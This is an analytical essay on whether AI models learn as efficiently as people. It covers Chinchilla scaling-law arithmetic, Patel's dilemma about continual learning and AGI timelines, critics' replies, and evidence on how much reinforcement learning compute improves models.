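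Patel replies that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, despite missing much of this input. Blindness is the stronger evidence, because vision makes up nearly all of the sensory data in such estimates. If people can do without it, those $2 \times 10^{15}$ bits can't be what makes human learning work. He also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This argument is weaker because he gives no figure for signing, and a child in a signing family may see a lot of it.

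### Whether larger models would close the gap

Larger networks learn more from the same text, so size might explain why models need more data than people do. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses and leading models at about 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is worth roughly one weight, the brain is 20 times larger.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula for answering this in 2022, after training over 400 models. People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model they built with it. For a network with $N$ weights trained on $D$ tokens, the final pretraining loss, meaning the average error in predicting the next token, is

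$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the extra error from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra error from limited data. Experiments determine the five constants.

The compute needed for training is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer gets the lowest loss when a small percentage increase in $N$ would reduce the loss by as much as the same increase in $D$:

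$$\alpha\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

At that point, the size term is $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. Now let the network become infinitely large, so that the size term disappears. The data term can then grow by a factor of $1+\beta/\alpha$ before the total loss returns to where it was. If $D'$ is the smaller amount of data that gives this loss,

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

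Only the two exponents matter. Their estimated values have changed since 2022 because *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed most of the original data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted the same formula to 117 training runs on computer code.

| Fit | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Data saved by infinite size |
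|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, corrected | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.4853 | 0.2983 | 5.0 times |

Patel rounds the saving to about 10 times and says that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which the table supports. These factors are approximate, because *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that more flexible methods fit the Chinchilla data better than this formula does. But only an enormous error would turn a saving of 7 or 8 times into one of 50,000.

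The derivation assumes that the developer starts from the best balance of model size and data, but companies usually don't. Llama 3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per weight. The corrected formula implies that an infinitely large network would need about 1/33 as much data to match it, or some 460 billion tokens, which is still about 2,300 times a person's 200 million. This estimate extrapolates well beyond the models in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which had up to about 16 billion weights and were trained on up to about 500 billion tokens.

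Developers could also train differently, but until recently they had little reason to because fresh text was plentiful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that repeating the same text up to four times works almost as well as finding new text, but that the benefit then fades quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) looked for the best result they could get from 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's estimate for a person. They repeated the text many times and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. To stop the networks from memorising the text, they also held the weights closer to zero with a penalty up to 30 times the usual strength. They estimate that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well, even with unlimited compute.

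Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of networks with 18 billion weights in total learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. Multiplying this tenfold saving by the 33-fold saving from size would reduce Llama 3's requirement to about 45 billion tokens, roughly 230 times a person's. But this overstates the combined saving, because Q Labs' saving already comes partly from using more weights. It also may not hold for large models. Kim and colleagues' projections suggest that their own saving would persist with more data, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that replacing fresh text with repeated or paraphrased text helps less as models and datasets grow.

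All of these savings concern pretraining loss, which is an odd measure of human learning. People are worse than language models at predicting the next token, so a person would never reach the loss that these calculations hold fixed. The formula also doesn't describe how quickly a trained model picks up a new task. A reader of Patel's essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast pointed out that a modest fall in loss might take a model past a threshold where it learns much faster from its context or from reinforcement learning. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that size alone won't let a model get through pretraining on a childhood's worth of text.

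### Comparing learners with the same head start

Arguably, most of the gap comes from unfairly comparing a person who has years of experience with a network that starts with random weights. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people depend on that experience by disguising objects such as ladders, keys and monsters in a simple platform game. When the main visual cues were hidden together, players took over 20 minutes to finish, compared with less than two in the original game, and many resorted to memorising moves. An AI agent playing a related game was largely unaffected when the researchers removed the cues to what objects were and did, because it had never used them.

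Networks can also learn quickly from scratch in small enough environments. EfficientZero V2, an AI system from 2024, learns a model of an Atari game and uses it to plan its moves. After about two hours of play per game, it beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 games. It failed badly at others, scoring 100 in Private Eye, where the human score was about 70,000. So deep learning doesn't always need vast amounts of experience, although EfficientZero V2 achieves its efficiency by using much more computation per hour of play. Nobody has made this work for the real world. If a general learning algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and games and then learn to drive in 30 hours, Waymo and Tesla would presumably have used it.

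The fairest test may be to give a trained model and an educated adult the same unfamiliar material, which the model can learn in context. One reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay suggested that models learn a new language this way with much less data than people need, and Amodei told Patel that models are very good at learning within a context of a million tokens. By this measure, models might need no more data than people, or even less.

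Second Thoughts doubted in 2025 that models were learning anything new in context, and suggested that the context might only be activating ideas from training. It argued that if models could pick up an idea from a few examples, they should have been able to solve ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version of the test. The score doesn't show how much practice on similar puzzles went into it, but inability to solve them is no longer a reason for doubt. In-context learning doesn't test long-term retention, and whether it can substitute for learning on the job is a separate dispute.

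Patel has a reply to the charge of unfairness. If pretraining is the model's evolution and childhood, the model should need little teaching to learn a new skill, just as an educated adult doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Yet according to Patel's essay, AI companies employ at least hundreds of experts for each skill to write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up rubrics. Data suppliers advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. GRPO also has the model attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might try a textbook problem once or twice.

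His evidence is mostly job advertisements, which show what companies buy rather than how little data a model could learn from. A company selling a model to millions of customers has good reason to pay for extra reliability. Kim and colleagues' work suggests that standard methods waste a lot of data even after pretraining. When they continued training on mathematical text, their approach did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual one did with 73 billion. But 4 billion tokens is still 20 times all the language that Patel's 18-year-old has heard or read, and those tokens covered a single subject.

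Patel accepts that wasteful training can make commercial sense. Nobody would train a person who had to read every public GitHub repository to become a competent programmer, but a model has to do it only once, and the cost is spread over billions of sessions. One reader objected that companies should therefore build on what models do well instead of worrying about human learning. Patel agreed that it makes sense to keep scaling, but said the comparison with people shows what remains to be solved before AGI.

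The cost is easiest to spread when many customers need the same skill. A company can buy any amount of practice material for Excel because accountants everywhere use it in similar ways. But the only relevant examples of the biologist's macrophages may be the slides already in her lab.

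## The argument that short timelines and this kind of training do not fit together

If a model could learn from the slides in the biologist's lab, nobody would have to prepare it for them in advance. In his December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel turned this thought into an argument against people who expect AGI within a few years and are also enthusiastic about the current expansion of reinforcement learning. It has three premises:

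1. Either models will soon learn on the job, directing their own learning, or they won't.
2. If they will, building skills into them beforehand is pointless.
3. If they won't, AGI is not near.

It follows that either the training is pointless or AGI is not near. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks AGI is near and the training is worthwhile has to reject a premise.

Patel also argues that AI companies expect models to remain poor at generalising and at learning on the job. The companies pay heavily to teach models to use a browser or build financial models in Excel, and he thinks they wouldn't do this if they expected models to pick up such skills at work.

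He could be right about what the companies expect and still be wrong about AGI, because companies can misjudge how fast AI will improve. A company might also expect little progress in on-the-job learning and still think AGI is near, if it doesn't believe AGI requires it. Amodei seems to hold this view. He told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning may not be necessary, and he was confident that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would exist by 2028.

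Learning on the job comes in degrees, so the first premise is less certain than it looks. Patel accepts that there are degrees. He expected that in 2026 companies would release something they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress, but he thought reaching the human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He compares this with in-context learning, which GPT-3 showed to be powerful in 2020 and which developers are still improving. Until models reach the human level, they would learn something from their work but would still need to be capable from the start, so training them beforehand would be worth paying for.

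Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had already described such a period. In a comment that the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), Kokotajlo imagined a developer adding a round of fine-tuning every week and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He called this a "janky" solution that better methods would replace within the year. Neither man expects human-level learning to arrive all at once, which is the case where the dilemma is strongest.

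### Skills that every copy can use

Patel anticipates the objection that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having the model learn it again for every user or company. He agrees this makes sense for common tools such as browsers and terminals, so even in the original essay he doesn't think all of this training is pointless.

A simple calculation shows where the objection works. Let $B$ be the one-off cost of building a skill in, $c$ the cost of learning it at one workplace, and $n$ the number of workplaces that need it. Building it in is cheaper when

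$$B < nc.$$

Suppose a spreadsheet skill takes 1,000 training tasks. If each task costs $2,000, the top of the usual price range, plus the $2,400 of compute that Erdil and colleagues estimated, then the total cost of building in the skill, $B$, is $4.4 million. Suppose also that a model that learns as well as a person would need $500 of compute and staff time to learn the skill at each firm. Building it in is then cheaper if more than 8,800 firms need it, and far more firms than that use spreadsheets.

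For the biologist's slides, $n$ is 1, and nobody would spend $4.4 million to save $500. Patel replies that much more work is like this than people realise. Workers do a hundred things a day that depend on judgement and on context they picked up on the job. These tasks differ between people, and even from day to day for the same person. He concludes that no predefined set of skills is enough to automate even a single job.

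Patel could also have given a stronger answer, because he expects AGI to consist of billions of human-like minds that can copy and merge what they learn. If one copy could learn spreadsheets at the first firm and pass the skill to all the others, the company would pay $500 once instead of $4.4 million. Training models in advance would then be wasteful even for common tools, as long as the copies could share a skill without sharing the first firm's private data. So the objection succeeds against a model that learns separately at each firm but is much weaker against models that pool what they learn.

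Spreading the cost also doesn't explain why it is so high. Beren Millidge, whom Patel quotes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, sees the billions of dollars spent on doctors, PhDs and other specialists as a return to expert systems, older AI programs that had specialists' knowledge coded directly into them. Now the specialists write out examples of their reasoning, and the model learns to imitate them. Millidge takes the need for so much of this material as a sign that models lack "the critical core of learning", and it moved him slightly towards longer timelines. His caution seems right, because the spending is good evidence that today's models learn inefficiently but little evidence of how long that will last.

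### What company spending reveals

Some people who expect AGI soon told Patel that companies need this training to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to make models learn efficiently. He replied that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make a consultant's PowerPoint slides, so companies could skip that training if they thought such a researcher was close.

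But slides bring in money, so a model that makes better ones this year can help pay for the research that makes it obsolete. Amodei told Patel in February that AI companies need revenue to raise funds and buy more compute.

If training a model in office skills pays for itself within nine months, a company should go ahead even if it is certain that a human-like learner will arrive in two years. If it is unsure of the date, it has a further reason to pay, because the skills will keep earning money if the learner is late. Spending on this training therefore shows only that companies don't expect a good learner to arrive before the training has paid for itself, which is a much weaker claim than that they believe AGI is a decade away.

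A company may also expect faster progress than its compute purchases suggest. Amodei said that Anthropic can't buy all the compute his forecasts would justify, because it would go bankrupt if the revenue came late.

Longer commitments would be stronger evidence. StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a summary of an August 2026 episode, mentions Google's reported plan to buy Mechanize, which sells training tasks, for about $2 billion. A company that buys a supplier rather than a batch of tasks probably expects to need such tasks for years, though Google may mainly want Mechanize's staff. The most useful figure would be how much each company spends on environments compared with research into better ways of learning, but companies don't publish it.

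### Whether practice could produce the learner

Patel's dilemma assumes that practising with Excel mainly teaches a model to use Excel. But AI companies hope that completing millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will turn a model into a general problem solver, as Patel explains in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast published on 26 June 2026. Such a model could make progress on an open-ended project for weeks despite mistakes and unclear instructions, and would learn quickly from whatever it encountered along the way.

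If that is right, the training is worthwhile because it creates the ability to learn on the job. Its inefficiency would hardly matter, because the company pays for the training once, while users benefit from how well the finished model learns within a session. GPT-3 is a precedent, since it learned from examples in its context although its developers had trained it only to predict text.

Patel calls it an open empirical question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments, instead of billions, would produce a human-like intelligence within the context window. He debated the point in August 2026 with Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*. Patel says that human expert data underlies most of today's progress and that he had expected its supply to limit what comes next. Greenblatt expects skills to transfer more widely. He says current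 models don't seem like narrow savants and can already match mediocre machine learning researchers at research, though he adds that mediocre researchers aren't much help.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Mowshowitz takes Patel to believe that AI learns to do something only from checkable examples of it, although it can combine what it has learned to do somewhat new things. Mowshowitz rejects this even as an account of current models. A reader commenting on his post asks which checkable examples taught today's models everything they can do and, if the models built their abilities out of simpler examples, how simple those examples can be. If very simple ones count, the rule hardly limits what AI could learn.

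This is a good objection to the rule, but Patel's argument doesn't depend on the rule. A model's skills could transfer quite widely without the model knowing how a particular lab prepares its slides. For the companies' bet to succeed, practice has to improve learning itself, so that the model can learn the lab's method from only a few of its slides. Gains on new tasks of a familiar kind wouldn't be enough to show this.

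### Whether most jobs need so much local learning

Before Patel wrote his December essay, critics had challenged the premise that AGI is far off unless models learn on the job. Greenblatt, Mowshowitz and Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, all replied to his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". Their replies therefore discuss how much continual learning matters, but not what company spending shows.

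Greenblatt agreed with much of the essay and expected AI's effects to become extreme in about 2032. But he considered the gap in self-checking and sample efficiency a matter of degree, and he doubted that learning was the main obstacle in most work. In 2025, agents couldn't match a software engineer who had three hours for a task, mostly, he thought, because they were bad at acting over many steps or were confused. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably work for Patel's podcast chores. The model could even run the training itself, but no company had turned this into an easy product.

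He then rejected the premise, because he expected AI to reach a very high level of performance without learning as efficiently as people do. Developers could build large numbers of environments, use extra compute where feedback is scarce, and train one model on far more data than any person sees, then deploy many copies of it. He thought AI would probably automate AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

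Patel's experience gives some support to each side. In June 2025 he rated models 5 out of 10 at text tasks such as picking clips from a transcript, and by February 2026 he gave them 7 out of 10 for picking clips. The ratings are informal, but the models improved without learning anything from working for him, as Greenblatt would expect. Yet Patel still employed people for this work. In November he said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but can't be his video editor.

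That contrast suggests that the editing job requires something other than raw problem-solving ability, though not necessarily on-the-job learning. Greenblatt said in August that when AI can replace a video editor depends heavily on how hard companies work on improving AI's understanding of video. A job done entirely in text would be a better test, because poor vision couldn't explain a failure.

Lambert objected to the goal of making AI learn as people do. He compared it to trying to build a bird when engineers already have the Wright brothers' aeroplane and want to turn it into a Boeing 737. He wrote that language model systems will learn continually, though not in the way humans do. He thought this mostly required better systems around the models, which would collect a person's documents, messages and past work and put the relevant parts in the model's context.

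GPT-5 Pro estimated that everything Lambert had published on Interconnects came to only 500,000 tokens, which would fit in the context window of some existing models. Lambert hadn't tried this, and hardly anyone had given a model that much material. He expected better context management in 2026 and learning that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

An archive of published articles leaves out much of what an editor knows, such as which drafts the writer threw away and why. Some of that could be recorded, and companies have a growing reason to record it. But Lambert used a different standard from Patel. He didn't think AGI had to be a drop-in replacement for human workers, and he considered the models of 2025 to be a form of AGI already. By Patel's definition, making workers much more productive isn't enough for a system to count as AGI. Lambert's reply shows that AI could be extremely useful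 without human-like learning, but not that it could take over most jobs without it.

**Mowshowitz** blamed much of Patel's trouble on how Patel was using the models. If a few paragraphs of Patel's writing were enough to teach a model his style, Patel could collect good examples and supply them at the start of every session. If Claude Code kept undoing an improvement because a summary left out the reason, it could write the reason in a comment beside the code, as programmers do. For tastes that are harder to describe, Mowshowitz suggested memory features, periodic fine-tuning, or a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that a developer trains and attaches to a fixed model. He thought a team could solve the problem by combining perhaps ten such tricks.

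Mowshowitz also disputed the saxophone comparison. He argued that a model's "pupils" can read millions of tokens of notes and build their own tools, and that a teacher can send the same pupil back in the same mental state as often as needed. He was sure that, with enough work, he could program a robot to play the saxophone almost perfectly. He may be right, but a program written for one instrument is the kind of custom solution that Patel says is too much trouble to build for every small part of a job.

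His comparison with human training is harder to answer. Patel writes that people don't need a special phase to rehearse every piece of software they might use. Mowshowitz points out that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and that employees in many jobs don't earn their employer a profit for years. He accepts an estimate by Anthropic's Claude Opus that people spend an hour learning for every two hours they work, and that slightly less than half of that learning happens on the job. An estimate from a language model isn't strong evidence, but people plainly learn a lot before they are useful.

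The doctor's career also supports Patel's argument. Medical school prepares doctors to work in any hospital, so it is like training that every copy of a model can use. In residency, doctors treat real patients under supervision, which is close to the experience he thinks models are missing.

Mowshowitz suggested that a company could invest just as heavily in an AI built for one role, which would pass unfamiliar cases to a supervisor. He thought few companies did so because models were improving too quickly for the investment to be worthwhile. In February 2026 he bet that Claude Opus 4.6 could learn to do most of a video editor's tasks within six months if it received as much human attention as a new editor. He allowed for copious notes and continual supervision. A human editor needs less supervision over time, so an employer would want to know how much the model would still need after six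 months.

Researchers at Anthropic had made a blunter version of this case to Patel, arguing that office work is so valuable, and data about it so easy to collect, that companies could automate it within five years even if progress in AI otherwise stalled. Patel guessed in June 2025 that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped. They disagree about how much of a job is the same everywhere. In his June 2026 essay, Patel says he thinks a shared training run can't contain knowledge of how the parts of an organisation fit together, how to work with the people there on a larger project, or which mistakes are common in that setting. Neither Patel nor the people who replied to him measure how much of a typical job consists of such knowledge.

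### How Patel's position changed

Patel had stopped using the word "pointless" by the summer of 2026. In his June essay, he credits reinforcement learning on verifiable outcomes with producing an agent that can find its way around an unfamiliar problem, try several strategies and recover when one fails. He considers such an agent at least "competent enough to start getting some real-world experience". He argues that reinforcement learning makes models good enough to benefit from real work, just as pretraining made them good enough to benefit from reinforcement learning.

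Patel illustrates this with a scenario for the end of 2027. An agent works alongside someone for a week. If the person approves of the result, the developer trains what the agent learned into the base model, which then becomes slightly better at work close to what it already knew. Each repetition extends the model's abilities further beyond the tasks it practised before release. By then, Patel thinks, AI would improve mainly through this experience in deployment.

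That concedes the dilemma's second premise. Advance training is worthwhile even if models will soon learn on the job, because a model that fails at everything it tries has little useful experience to learn from. Companies also have a reason to teach models office skills even if they have no doubts about AGI, because an agent has to be fairly good at office work before anyone will let it practise in an office.

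Patel still held his other main claims, that each workplace provides too little data for today's inefficient training and that lasting skill has to be stored in the model's weights instead of its context. He described the current model as a "genius grad student who has never been allowed to take an internship". He also had not predicted human-level learning by 2027. In December he had expected an early, partial version to arrive first, and the scenario is closer to that.

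Patel's timeline changed more in the autumn. After the August debate, he said Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that automating AI research could pack years of progress into one. Greenblatt's median dates were around 2031 for that automation and 2033 for AI that outdoes people at any job. On 13 November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away. He now expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said this was most of a decade away or more.

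His new reasoning relies on automated AI researchers, a route he had called "super implausible" in December 2025. It also removes the dilemma's third premise, because AGI can be near even if today's models can't learn on the job, provided they can help build models that do. Patel still thinks the missing ability matters, but he has changed his mind about how long models will lack it. On 24 November he said that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their weakness at learning makes them less productive.

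In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz discussed such revisions, including Patel's, and wrote that people should have made many of them months earlier. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, but not by much.

Lambert again disagreed with Patel, but this time he was the more sceptical of the two. He had said in 2025 that continual learning was no real obstacle. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), published that October, he predicted that within a few years models would become superhuman at engineering the large computing systems used for AI. He wrote that this would make experiments much easier but wouldn't make the models "dramatically different in nature".

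## What additional reinforcement learning compute buys

AI companies could spend far more on reinforcement learning than they do now. Whether that would turn a model into a general problem solver depends partly on how much the model improves with each increase in compute. Pessimists point out that a model learns little from one attempt at a task.

### How much a score can teach

If a model passes a task with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

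$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information, where one bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. The score carries 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time and 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. A model that almost always fails learns very little from failing again.

The model may have to generate a huge number of tokens to get that score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared this with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can't learn more than that from each token of text. Late in pretraining, the model can already predict most tokens fairly well, and Ord estimates that it can still learn about 3 bits from each one.

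Ord based his estimate for reinforcement learning on DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on each competition maths problem at first and about 23,000 after an update in May 2025. At that length, a pass-or-fail score gives the model less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guessed that an attempt would take a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000, depending mostly on the length of the attempts.

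Reinforcement learning also uses hardware less efficiently than pretraining, because most of the work is generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed and pretraining at 15–35%.

Ord's figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and he warns against relying on them too heavily. A grader that gives partial credit can convey more than one bit. Much of the information in pretraining is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a forum comment. His best guess is that models will still become very good at whatever they practise but gain less in other areas.

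Patel added in November 2025 that low pass rates make the problem worse. Suppose an untrained model has to complete "The sky is" by choosing from 100,000 tokens. Pretraining shows it the right word, which gives it about 17 bits of information. With reinforcement learning, the model guesses a word, finds out that it was wrong and guesses again, gaining about 0.0002 bits each time. Patel also argued that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly the same amount of compute, so a model that started from nothing would spend most of its training at pass rates so low that the scores give it almost no information.

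The two formulas he compared don't measure quite the same thing. If a question has only two possible answers, learning that one is wrong reveals the other, so both methods should teach the model the same amount, yet the formulas give different amounts. With 100,000 possible answers, the methods do differ in how much they teach.

Developers avoid the least informative pass-or-fail scores by starting from a strong model and choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how the company filtered problems for a reasoning model in two rounds. The model first attempted each problem 16 times, and the company kept those with a pass rate of 5–80%. The model then attempted each remaining problem 128 times, and the company kept those with a pass rate of 10–80%. Within that final range, a pass-or-fail score carries at least 0.47 bits of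 information.

Choosing tasks this way doesn't help much with long projects. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who pointed out that a model learning to manage month-long projects would get one bit of information a month. People learn much more than that from a project. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur on her second company, who learned a great deal from her first, but very little of it from whether that first company succeeded.

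### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works surprisingly well given how little information it provides. Beren Millidge tries to explain why in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He says that a model can go from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or thousand training steps, and that ten steps are often enough for a strong gain. Microsoft capped each step at 12,000 attempts, so ten steps would supply at most 120,000 bits of pass-or-fail scores, or 15 kilobytes.

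Millidge answers that those bits are all about success at the task, which is what the developer wants. Pretraining supplies far more information, but most of it has little to do with any particular task. He points out that developers can also train a model to imitate its own successful attempts, which gives it something to learn from every token. If the quantity of information were what mattered, this would work far better than reinforcement learning, but he says it works worse.

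Millidge calls his account speculative, but it fits developers' use of mid-training before reinforcement learning. A few well-aimed bits can adjust a model that already has most of what it needs, but they can't teach a model a language from scratch, so mid-training helps by leaving less for reinforcement learning to teach. Older game-playing systems had no such head start, and Millidge says they needed millions of hours of play to learn Atari games that people learn in minutes.

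The benefit of extra reinforcement learning depends on the model it is applied to. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this in chess by pretraining models on human play and then applying reinforcement learning. More pretraining kept raising the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because each token provides little information, but its returns diminish faster than those of pretraining only if the information per token also falls faster as training continues. That may well happen, because harder tasks need longer attempts and still end in a single score. Measuring the returns directly is a better way to find out than inferring them from the rate of information.

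### How Ord reached a factor of a million

Ord attempted this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), using charts that OpenAI published when it launched its reasoning models. The charts showed the models' scores on AIME, an American maths competition. One chart for o1 plotted the score against reinforcement learning compute, and another plotted it against inference compute, which the model uses to think about each problem.

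1. With 100 times more inference compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%.
2. Reinforcement learning therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more compute. A later chart supports this, since 10,000 times more reinforcement learning took OpenAI's models from about 26% to 88%.
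3. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times more inference compute to gain as much.
4. A factor of 1,000 is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many, and six tenfold increases make a factor of 1,000,000.

The slope in the first two steps is fairly well supported, because it is consistent across the o1 and o3 charts. Ord also found that o3, with about 10 times the reinforcement learning compute of o1, needed a third as many tokens to reach the same scores, as his rule predicts.

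The conversion to GPT generations is much less certain. One of the two estimates behind it comes from AI systems that play board games. The calculation also doubles the number of tenfold increases, which doubles any error in that number. If 100 times more inference compute were enough to match a GPT generation, the answer would be 10,000 instead of a million. All of this assumes that one company's methods from 2024 and 2025, measured mainly on competition maths, indicate what later methods will achieve.

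Ord's point about cost doesn't depend on the conversion. Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it used so little compute. If reinforcement learning adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord estimated that using a million times Grok 4's total training compute would take five years of the world's electricity. He thought reasoning might improve by another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before scaling stopped being cheap.

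After that, he expected most gains to come from longer thinking, which customers pay for every time they use the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast, and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

### A controlled experiment

Better data had appeared a month before Ord's second analysis. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to compare training methods. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion weights on maths problems. They kept 1,000 problems out of training, and after every 100 steps the model attempted each of them 16 times. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate $R_C$ after an amount of compute $C$:

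$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $A$ is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and extrapolated it to the second half. The model's actual results stayed close to the prediction. A developer can therefore try several methods for a while, extrapolate their curves, and continue only with the method predicted to perform best.

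The method that works best early in training may fall behind later. Larger batches and longer attempts slowed the model's improvement at first but raised the ceiling on its performance. Raising the numerical precision of the network's last layer lifted that ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, and some formulas for updating the weights had higher ceilings than others. A bigger model beat the 8-billion-weight model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

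Other choices mostly affected how quickly the model improved. For example, letting the chips that generate attempts work continuously reduced idle time, so the model reached roughly the same ceiling sooner. How the algorithm scaled the scores made little difference. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from their finished method, most versions reached similar ceilings at different speeds.

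With the finished method, $B$ was about 2 in one set of tests. At that value, the formula implies that 9 times more compute takes the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain, and extra compute after that adds very little. In OpenAI's charts, by contrast, scores kept rising as compute increased 10,000-fold.

These results are compatible because the formula describes one model practising repeatedly on one fixed set of problems, whereas OpenAI could change the model, the problems and the method between o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues' experiment shows that the gains from a particular training run eventually level off. It doesn't show where they would level off for a company that keeps changing its models, problems and methods, or what happens outside maths and code, the only subjects it covered.

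### Straight lines and ceilings in 2026

In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that Anthropic saw log-linear gains across a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks. On such a trend, the score rises by the same amount each time compute grows tenfold. He said that pretraining scaled the same way and was still producing gains.

Ord's charts show the same pattern that Amodei described. At the slope Ord measured, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds about 16 percentage points on AIME. That can look like steady progress or ruinous expense, depending on how many more tenfold increases a company can afford. Amodei gave no slopes, so we can't tell from his statement whether Anthropic gets more improvement from its compute than OpenAI did.

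Other companies reported similar trends that spring. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows that the model's single-attempt pass rate and its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts both grew log-linearly on training tasks. Scores also rose on tasks the model hadn't practised. Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps.

During training, Microsoft raised the maximum length of its model's attempts in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. When a better pretrained model became available, Microsoft trained it to imitate successful attempts from the earlier run, then continued reinforcement learning from there. We would expect this pattern if each model and setup has its own ceiling and the developer keeps moving to a higher one.

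A straight-line fit also doesn't show how close the ceiling is. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-weight model for 200 steps and fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to its scores. The two fits were often almost impossible to tell apart. When training continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, a version trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. A version trained on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both curves predicted maths scores better than coding and planning scores.

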